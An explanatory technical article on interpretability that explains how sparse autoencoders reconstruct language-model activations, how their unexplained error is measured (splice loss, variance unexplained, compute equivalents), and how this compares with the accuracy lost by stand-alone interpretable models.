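# What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and what stand-alone interpretable models lose in accuracy

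## Explaining a trained network, or replacing it with a readable model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a machine-learning system has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. This research is needed because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training produces a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs through long chains of arithmetic, with no labels on the intermediate steps.

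Researchers have two broad ways to get a readable account of what a trained network knows. They can describe the network's internals in terms people can follow, often using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or they can build a separate model that people can read from the start and use it for predictions instead. Descriptions of a network leave part of it out. Readable models usually predict less well than opaque ones, though researchers dispute how much less and whether the gap is unavoidable.

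### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training adjusts the network so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability, and the usual score is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the T tokens of a text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

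The loss uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30 nats. Guessing evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. Even a rise of 0.1 nats per token means that the geometric mean of the probability on the correct token has dropped by about a tenth.

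Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the network holds a vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is the activation. Each layer has an attention module, which mainly moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received and do not overwrite it. Barez and colleagues write the update, leaving out a normalisation step, as

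$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its part. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier components have written, which makes it a natural place to look for what the network has worked out so far.

Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large models, and that mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

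### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It tries to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a long dictionary of directions. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with h for the activation, the encoder and decoder are

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

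The activation has n entries and the dictionary has m, where m is larger than n. f is a list of m strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in activation space. From here on, a feature means one such direction together with its strength. The difference $h - \hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error, which some researchers call dark matter.

The sparsity rule forces most strengths to zero. In the original recipe it is a penalty in the training objective:

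$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Later designs build sparsity into σ. A Top-k SAE keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

In a toy example, activations have three entries and the dictionary has four directions: (1, 0, 0) for French text, (0, 1, 0) for text inside quotation marks, (0, 0, 1) for numbers, and (−0.6, −0.8, 0) for computer code. The encoder has no biases. It takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and keeps any result above 0.5.

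| Activation | Dot products | Features kept | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.0, 0.3) | 2.0, 1.0, 0.3, −2.0 | French 2.0, quotation 1.0 | (2.0, 1.0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| (−0.9, −1.2, 0) | −0.9, −1.2, 0, 1.5 | code 1.5 | (−0.9, −1.2, 0) | none |
| (1.4, −0.8, 0) | 1.4, −0.8, 0, −0.2 | French 1.4 | (1.4, 0, 0) | (0, −0.8, 0) |

In the top row, the SAE finds two features and drops a faint trace of a number. In the middle row, two non-zero entries of the activation are a single feature, which shows what the dictionary is for. The bottom row is a French comment inside a program. Both directions are in the dictionary, and French at strength 2 plus code at strength 1 would rebuild the activation exactly. But the two directions point partly against each other, so the encoder misses the code and understates the French. Older dictionary methods searched for the best combination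 for each activation. That search would be too slow for a modern language model, so an SAE makes a single pass instead.

The penalty version also shrinks the strengths of the features it keeps. For the top row with λ = 0.6, the strengths that minimise the objective are 1.7, 0.7, 0 and 0. The same two features are active, but each is 0.3 too weak, and the squared error is 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the threshold version. This shrinkage is one reason for the Top-k and JumpReLU designs.

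Dropping the sparsity rule altogether would remove the error but also the explanation. For example, six features, one for each direction along the three axes, can rebuild any three-entry activation perfectly, but we learn nothing about French or code from them. An SAE also doesn't label its features. People or automated tools infer the labels from what the inputs that most activate each feature have in common. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it, and a raw dictionary entry has not yet been shown to do both.

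### World models, and what makes one readable

A world model predicts what happens next in some environment, given its present state and an action, or given the data so far. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI programs contained explicit models of this kind. In the late 1960s, SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table using a hand-coded model, an approach that could not handle much more complex environments.

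Researchers disagree about whether today's language models contain a world model. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets at random, which would not be expected if it had a consistent street map. Quanta Magazine describes what such networks learn as "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that work case by case without forming a whole. If that is right, there may be no tidy world model to extract. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* predicts that more advanced systems will have one. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis has proposed building a stand-alone world model instead.

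A world model is stand-alone if it makes predictions through its own workings instead of describing another network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. She says designers constrain a model's form to suit the field, often by keeping it small, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

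Her best-known example predicts one outcome and not a whole environment, but it shows how short a readable model can be. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. Their error rates on that data were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use and that takes more than 130 factors.

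### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes, using "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's outputs. If the imitation were perfect, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. A useful explanation must therefore differ from the black box somewhere. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. One that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which group a particular case belongs to. Even an imitation that matches every output may compute those outputs differently. For example, a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race can have an accurate imitation that does use race, because race is correlated with both.

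Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the dilemma by measuring a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation less complex than the model must then disagree with it on at least one input. This is nearly true by definition, and it does not establish how much they disagree on the inputs that matter. Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler when they only have to hold in a limited region.

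Defenders of explanation accept that it is inexact but deny that this is a fatal flaw. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations with the idealisations of science, which are false in known ways but still useful if their users keep track of where they depart from the truth. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add evidence from practice. In one study, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. This result suggests that explanations are useful in ordinary cases, but it offers much less reassurance about the rare case where the explanation fails.

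An SAE is not quite the kind of explanation Rudin criticizes. It re-describes the activations at one layer, and the network still has to compute those activations and everything after them, so even a perfect SAE would not make any part of the network redundant. Her worry still applies because an SAE uses only a few features to describe each token. Such a description generally leaves part of the activations unexplained, and the user does not know in advance on which tokens that part matters.

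Rudin also argues that people give up little accuracy by choosing a readable model, and she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She reports that simple methods usually do about as well as neural networks on data in tables with meaningful columns. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Being able to read the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors helped more than any choice of algorithm. She expects simple models to do well because finite data often allow many different models that are almost equally accurate. She calls these the Rashomon set, and a large enough set probably contains a simple model.

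The main reply is that this evidence comes from the easier problems. Rudin notes that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the data arrive as raw pixels or sound and the system has to construct its own features. Text is surely closer to that case than to a table of prior offences. In vision, she cites a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with prototypes from its training images, at about the accuracy of an ordinary network. But the prototypes sit in a layer at the end of a deep network, and the earlier layers are as opaque as usual. COMPAS is also a weak comparison, since by her account experts designed it by hand and it would be readable if its owner published it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that Rudin led, still finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but reports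 that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. Barez and colleagues likewise describe models that are interpretable by design as losing accuracy with sparsity, and think that scale can recover it. So the accuracy gap, meaning how much worse a readable model predicts than the best opaque one on the same data, has to be measured task by task. It is near zero for some tables, but Rudin's evidence gives little reason to expect that for language.

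People can also misread a model that was built to be readable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the example of attention weights, which many researchers took as a built-in explanation of what a network was using until a series of studies disputed this.

### Error about a network and error about the world

CORELS chooses its rules by minimising the share of cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. The SAE objective has the same form, an error term plus λ times a measure of size. But the error term in CORELS compares predictions with whether people were arrested, while the SAE's compares a reconstruction with a vector inside a network. The SAE's error term therefore does not measure whether the network is right.

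In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn an explanation into a predictor and score it separately against the black box's output and the real outcome. An explanation can do well on either score and badly on the other. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a reliable model with a faithful explanation does not by itself justify a claim about how the world works.

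Reconstruction error, then, is the part of an activation that the SAE leaves unexplained but the network still uses. In the toy example, the SAE dropped 0.3 from the third entry of an activation, but the network's next layer still receives the full vector. Predictions get worse only if someone feeds the reconstruction back into the network in place of the activation. The resulting rise in cross-entropy is the splice loss.

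The accuracy gap consists of wrong predictions about the world, made by a model that people can read. If the arrest rules misjudge a 19-year-old man, anyone can see which rule caused the error and who else it will misjudge in the same way. But people need data or outside knowledge, as well as the rule itself, to discover that the rule is wrong, and until then a court that relies on it acts on the mistake.

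The part of a network that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained and the accuracy that interpretable models lose can sometimes both be measured in nats, but equal losses are not necessarily equally dangerous. Safety depends most on behavior that determines whether a system does serious harm, such as deception, pursuit of a hidden goal or compliance with harmful requests. It remains an open question whether the unexplained part of a capable network poses more risk of such behavior than the additional mistakes of a weaker but fully readable model.

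## Measuring what is lost when sparse features replace activations

To measure how much an SAE's reconstruction error matters, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the rest of the network. They report the effect using several scores, and the same SAE can look nearly perfect on one and poor on another.

### Splicing a reconstruction into the network

A splice takes five steps:

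1. Run the language model on a text up to a chosen layer and record the activation h of every token.
2. Encode each h with the SAE, which gives a few active features, and decode those features into the reconstruction ĥ.
3. Put ĥ into the network in place of h.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the probabilities they give for each next token.
5. Compute the cross-entropy and subtract that of an ordinary run on the same text.

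The network's weights stay as they were, and only the input to the later layers is different. If the correct token has a probability of 0.50 in the ordinary run and 0.45 in the spliced one, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 0.80 nats. The average rise over all tokens is the splice loss:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{splice}} - L$$

This average can be small because gains on some tokens offset losses on others. Many researchers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole probability distribution p of the ordinary run with the distribution q of the spliced one:

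$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero only if the two runs agree on every token in the vocabulary.

The loss also depends on where the SAE is spliced in. An SAE on the residual stream replaces everything the network has computed up to that layer, while an SAE on the output of one MLP replaces only what that MLP adds. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, residual-stream and MLP splices preserve most of the model's performance in the first two layers, do much worse in the next three, and then gradually improve with depth. Splices on attention outputs generally do more damage.

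### Fraction of variance unexplained

Researchers can also score an SAE without running the rest of the network. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared reconstruction error by the squared distance of the activations from their mean, $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|h_i-\hat h_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|h_i-\bar h\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the mean scores 1. Many papers report 1 − FVU instead, as variance explained.

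In the toy example of the previous section, the three squared errors were 0.09, 0 and 0.64, which add up to 0.73. The squared distances from the mean add up to 7.49, so the FVU is 0.73/7.49, or 9.7%. Nearly nine-tenths of the error comes from the French comment, where the SAE missed the computer code. The same total error would give the same FVU if it were spread evenly over all three activations, or if it fell on something the network never uses.

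Definitions of the error also vary. If we divided by the squared lengths of the toy activations without subtracting the mean, we would get 7.3%. *SharedSAE* (2026), for example, trains its dictionaries on an uncentred error like this but reports a centred one.

### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

FVU weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this weighting can badly distort the score. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten open-weight language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, using middle-layer residual-stream activations from five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Their standard SAE is a Top-k design with 64 active features and a dictionary with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions. For most models, they trained five copies of the SAE from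 different random seeds.

In many language models, a few activation entries have enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers produce these "massive activations", which turn the tokens into attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of later attention almost regardless of the text. As a result, the activations vary mostly along one direction, called the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

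Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The part of an error along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest, so the squared lengths add, and the score splits in two:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

"Content" is Delisle and Tan's word for everything outside PC1. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly, and less than 0.3% of their total error lies along it. Dropping that term gives

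$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

which held to within 0.2% on all nine models they checked.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the most extreme case, about 9,989 of every 10,000 units of activation variance lie along PC1 and 11 lie elsewhere. The SAEs miss about 3.7 units, nearly all of them outside PC1, so they explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The usual score, based on total variance, therefore understates the content error by a factor of about 890.

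Delisle and Tan also spliced one SAE per model back into the network. The last column of the table gives the splice loss with a correction they call PC1 bypass.

| Model | Loss before splice (nats) | Total variance unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Splice loss (nats) | Splice loss with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
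| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Total FVU is a poor predictor of splice loss here. It is 180 times lower for Qwen-2.5-7B than for Gemma-2-9B, yet Qwen's splice loss is over 40% higher. Content FVU ranks these two models correctly but misranks others. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU in the table but the second-highest splice loss. The worst splice, in Pythia-6.9B, lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a fifth.

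PC1 bypass subtracts the PC1 part of each activation before training, has the SAE reconstruct the rest, and adds the PC1 part back before the next layer. This helps because a standard SAE can leave almost no active features to represent the rest of the activation. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1. In Qwen, bypass cut the splice loss by 44% and the unexplained content variance from 33.0% to 21.8%. In the other models, the splice loss fell by 0.6% to 10.6%.

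Bypass copies the PC1 part directly from the real activation, so the features no longer account for it. The model relies on that part, since the loss rose by 6.1 nats when Delisle and Tan removed only the PC1 contribution of 141 closely aligned features in Qwen. Bypass also uses one extra number per token. When the total was held at 64 numbers per token, it kept between 68% and 80% of the improvement in content reconstruction on three models and 99.4% on Qwen. The splice losses come from one seed and 256 text sequences per model. They probably overstate what a large SAE would lose, because the dictionaries were small and had little training.

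Massive activations can also mislead researchers about which features matter. Take a signal of size a along PC1, whose direction is v, and two dictionary directions that lean to opposite sides of it:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. Giving each feature in the pair the strength a/(2 cos θ) rebuilds the signal exactly, because their components along u cancel. This works for any angle below 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many exact solutions, and SAEs trained from different seeds end up with different ones. Deleting one feature of the pair leaves the other's component along u uncancelled, which can badly damage the network's predictions. A researcher who ranks features by that damage will therefore put features that depend on the random seed at the top. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in a second training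 run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

Bypass raised the share of matched top-50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. In GPT-2, a penalty on feature strengths, as in the original SAE recipe, also raised the share, from 6.4% to 94.9%, because leaning pairs need a larger total strength than a single feature that points straight along PC1. The penalty changed reconstruction error and sparsity by less than 1%, so FVU would not have revealed the problem.

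How far this affects published SAEs depends on how their makers prepare the data. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was typically 2.1 times total FVU in Google's Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 times in Alibaba's Qwen Scope. But Qwen Scope's makers left out activations of extreme size during training, and removing about 0.8% of activations from the test as well lowered the ratio to about 1.03. For one OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2, the ratio was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 after the rescaling that OpenAI applies to each token. A figure for variance explained therefore means little unless readers know which tokens it covers and how they were scaled.

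### Training an SAE on the network's output

There is a more general reason why FVU and splice loss can disagree. For a small error e = h − ĥ, the change in loss is roughly

$$\Delta \approx -g^{\top}e + \tfrac12\, e^{\top}He$$

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation and H its curvature. Both depend on the direction of the error. An error in a direction that the later layers ignore costs nothing, and an error of the same length in another direction may be expensive. The numerator of FVU is just $e^{\top}e$, which treats all directions alike.

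Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used this difference to train better SAEs. Their standard SAE follows the original recipe. Their end-to-end SAE has the same structure, but they splice it in during training and replace the squared error in the objective with the KL divergence between the outputs of the spliced and original networks:

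$$\mathrm{KL} + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The language model's weights stay frozen. Nothing in this objective requires ĥ to resemble h.

They also trained a version whose loss adds the squared differences between the two networks' activations at later layers, to keep the computation after the splice close to the original. They chose three SAEs with similar splice losses, all from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, for a detailed comparison.

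| Training objective | Average active features per token | Features in use overall | Splice loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needs fewer than half as many active features as the standard SAE for the same splice loss. With equal numbers of active features, both new versions have less than 45% of the standard SAE's splice loss. Although the plain end-to-end SAE preserves the network's predictions better, it reconstructs the activations much worse at every layer from the splice onwards.

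This result also counts against relying on splice loss alone. Braun and colleagues note that the spliced network may reach similar outputs by a different route, for instance through a transformation in a later layer that the original network uses for something else. Describing that route would tell us little about how the original network works. The version with the later-layer term avoids much of this problem, since its reconstruction errors in the later layers are close to the standard SAE's. Braun and colleagues also respond to the objection that they were training on their own test, arguing that an explanation should account for as much of a network's performance as possible, so it is legitimate to improve that number directly. That seems fair if the goal is to predict the network's outputs, but less so if it is to understand how the network produces them.

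End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got about the same benefit by training normally and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, which reduced the splice loss by 20–50%. Several other light adjustments gave similar gains, and combining them added little, so Karvonen suspected a single, easily corrected source of error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to suit the SAE, but the network under study is then not quite the original.

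If a brief adjustment can remove up to half of the splice loss, that half probably didn't come from concepts missing from the dictionary. The adjustment also didn't make the features clearly more useful. Karvonen tested them on SAEBench, a collection of tests of how well features track and control known concepts, and some scores rose while others fell. The benchmark's paper, *SAEBench* (2025), treats a good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient.

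### What a given splice loss amounts to

Is a splice loss of 0.1 nats large or small? The most common way to put it on a scale is to compare it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether. If $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when every entry of the activation is set to zero, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L} = 1-\frac{\Delta}{L_{\text{zero}}-L}$$

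A score of 1 means the splice did no damage, and 0 means the reconstruction performed no better than a vector of zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this definition.

The denominator of this score is so large that it can hide big differences in splice loss. Zeroing the residual stream removes the token itself and everything earlier layers have added, which leaves later layers with almost no information to use. If this raises the loss from 2.7 nats to 10.8, the level of guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, the denominator is 8.1 nats. A splice loss of 0.09 nats then scores 98.9%, and one of 0.4 nats, over four times as large, still scores 95.1%.

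In an online discussion of the measure, one researcher guessed that GPT-2 would probably "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss, despite having a tiny fraction of its capabilities. Nobody in the discussion had measured this, but the figure is plausible. If the stronger model has a loss of 2.0 nats on some text, the weaker one has a loss of 3.0, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is 10.8, then replacing the strong model with the weak one recovers 7.8 of 8.8 nats, or 89%. Most of the improvement from random guessing to a good language model comes from predicting common words and simple grammar, which even a weak model gets right.

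Loss recovered works for comparing SAEs at the same layer of the same model, because the baseline is fixed and the ranking is the same as for splice loss. It is misleading as an absolute score. For its baseline, *SharedSAE* replaces activations with their mean instead of with zeros, which is less destructive and so gives the same SAE a lower score.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, instead proposed measuring how much training compute an ordinary language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced one. In 2024, while at OpenAI, they trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. With this SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE's loss recovered, measured against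 zeroing the activations, was 98.2%.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes the model with sparse features spliced in as equivalent to one trained with "roughly 10x less compute", so the splice loses the equivalent of about 90% of the original training compute.

A larger SAE would do better, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error, in effect the FVU after rescaling each token, as a function of the compute C spent on the SAE, measured as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute:

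$$\text{error}(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving a floor of 0.09. A joint fit to dictionary size and the number k of active features also has a floor, at about $0.27\,k^{-0.085}$, which is 18% for k = 128 however large the dictionary. No realistic value of k brings this floor down to 9%, so the two fits give different values, and both extrapolate well beyond the SAEs that anyone had trained. They are stronger evidence that a floor exists than they are for its exact value. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise or other kinds of structure.

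### Converting nats into compute

Language-model losses tend to fall with training compute along a power law. Write it as

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute would remove because text is not fully predictable. A spliced model has loss L + Δ. Let C′ be the compute at which an ordinary model has that loss:

$$L - E = A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L+\Delta-E = A\,C'^{-\alpha}$$

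Dividing the second equation by the first and solving for the ratio gives the compute equivalent:

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(1+\frac{\Delta}{L-E}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

If L = 2.7 and Δ = 0.09, close to the values for Llama-3.1-8B, and we assume E = 0 and α = 0.05, the bracket is 1.033. Raising it to the power −20 gives 0.52, so a 3% rise in loss is equivalent to cutting training compute by about half. With the same assumed constants, the loss from the Qwen-2.5-7B splice corresponds to 41% of the original training compute, or 60% after PC1 bypass.

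The answer depends heavily on constants that nobody knows exactly. The table keeps L and Δ fixed and varies the assumed law.

| Share of compute left | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| E = 1.7 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The range is less alarming than it looks, because the two constants are not independent. For small splice losses,

$$\frac{C'}{C} \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,(L-E)}\right)$$

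so only the product α(L − E) matters, which is the rate at which the loss falls as the logarithm of compute grows. Researchers who fit a law with a higher E to the same training runs will also get a higher α. The pairs (0, 0.05) and (1.7, 0.15) have products of 0.135 and 0.150 and give similar answers, 0.52 and 0.56. For larger losses, the choice of law matters more. A tenfold drop in compute, as with GPT-4, would take a splice loss of 0.33 nats by one of these laws and 0.41 by the other.

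There seems to be no newer compute equivalent for a plain SAE splice in a large model. Measuring one requires a family of smaller models trained the same way, or a reliable scaling law for them, and few research groups have either.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports a later, harsher test on a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. A language model predicted how active each feature would be from a written explanation of it, and the network then ran on those predictions. With every feature replaced in this way, the loss matched that of a Pythia model after 10–15% of its training data. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised the loss about as much, so the written explanations contributed very little. Gao and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-2, where automatically generated descriptions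 of the features accounted for only a small part of what the features themselves preserved. A low splice loss therefore shows that the features carry the information the network needs, but it doesn't show that people understand the features.

### Splicing several layers at once

All of the splice losses above come from replacing activations at a single point, while the rest of the network runs as usual. An account of the whole network in terms of features would have to hold at many layers together. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measure what happens to a set S of layers by comparing the joint splice loss with the sum of the individual ones:

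$$\text{interaction}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell\in S}\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

A value of zero means that the joint damage equals the sum of the single-layer damages. In Pythia-1.4B, with four layers replaced, ordinary SAEs had strongly negative values, especially when few features were active. The joint damage was therefore well below the sum, perhaps because information lost at one splice cannot be lost again at the next. Researchers cannot predict the effect of a joint splice by adding up single-layer results.

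When several SAEs are spliced into a model, a teacher-forced test gives each one the clean activation from an ordinary run, while a sequential test gives each one the activation produced by the earlier splices, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Only the sequential test shows how errors build up. With ordinary residual-stream SAEs, the teacher-forced test gives the same result as splicing in only the last SAE, because its reconstruction overwrites everything the earlier ones changed.

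Poduval and colleagues spliced ordinary SAEs sequentially into four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B, which raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.4 nats. That is 20 to 30 times the single-layer figure in Delisle and Tan's table, although the SAEs and the text were different. If a model starts at a loss of 2.7 nats, a rise of 1.6 nats would make it equivalent to a model trained with about 0.01% of the compute under one of the two assumed scaling laws, and 0.2% under the other.

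Poduval and colleagues reduced the damage by about half, to between 0.7 and 1.1 nats. They predicted each chosen layer's activation from the previous chosen layer with a linear formula, and trained the SAE only on the prediction error. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones (78–86% compared with 82–90%), but preserved the network's predictions better in the sequential test when 160 or more features were active. With fewer, ordinary SAEs did better.

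The same problem arises when researchers replace every MLP in a network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three tests: replacing one MLP at a time, replacing all of them but giving each the input it would receive in the original network, and replacing all of them and letting errors pass from one to the next. Replacements that exactly reproduced each MLP's computation would score about the same on all three. A large gap between the scores therefore suggests that the replacements compute something different from the originals, even if each scores well on its own.

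Researchers who trace a network's reasoning through its features usually avoid the accumulated damage by adding back the reconstruction error at each layer and token as an "error node". The replacement model then matches the original exactly on the prompt they are studying, but only because the error nodes carry what the features leave unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes that removing such nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

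## What the unexplained part of the activations contains

Reconstruction error can have several causes. If features are missing from the dictionary, researchers can train a larger one. If the activations contain structure that doesn't break down into a few active directions, they need a different method. Some of the error may also arise because the SAE inaccurately represents features it has already learned.

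### What an SAE can miss

An SAE has a limited number of dictionary entries, and training favours the features that reduce the error most. An entry for a feature that is active on a share p of tokens, with strength s, lowers the average squared error by about ps². If two features are equally strong, the rarer one is therefore less likely to get an entry and may appear only in a larger dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites research at Anthropic which found that how often a city, animal, food or chemical element occurs predicts whether an SAE learns a feature for it.

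A larger dictionary helps more when feature frequencies fall off faster. Suppose that all features are equally strong, that the i-th most common one is active on a share of tokens proportional to $i^{-1.1}$, and that the SAE learns the m most common. The missing features then contribute an error proportional to $m^{-0.1}$. A dictionary ten times as large removes only 21% of that error, and halving the error takes a dictionary about 1,000 times as large. If the exponent is 1.5, a dictionary four times as large halves the error. Larger SAEs also spend some of their new entries on finer versions of features that smaller SAEs already have.

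Activations may also have a dense part, which cannot be described with only a few directions. Random noise is the simplest example. It spreads over thousands of dimensions, so a few dozen active features can capture only a small part of it, whichever dictionary they come from.

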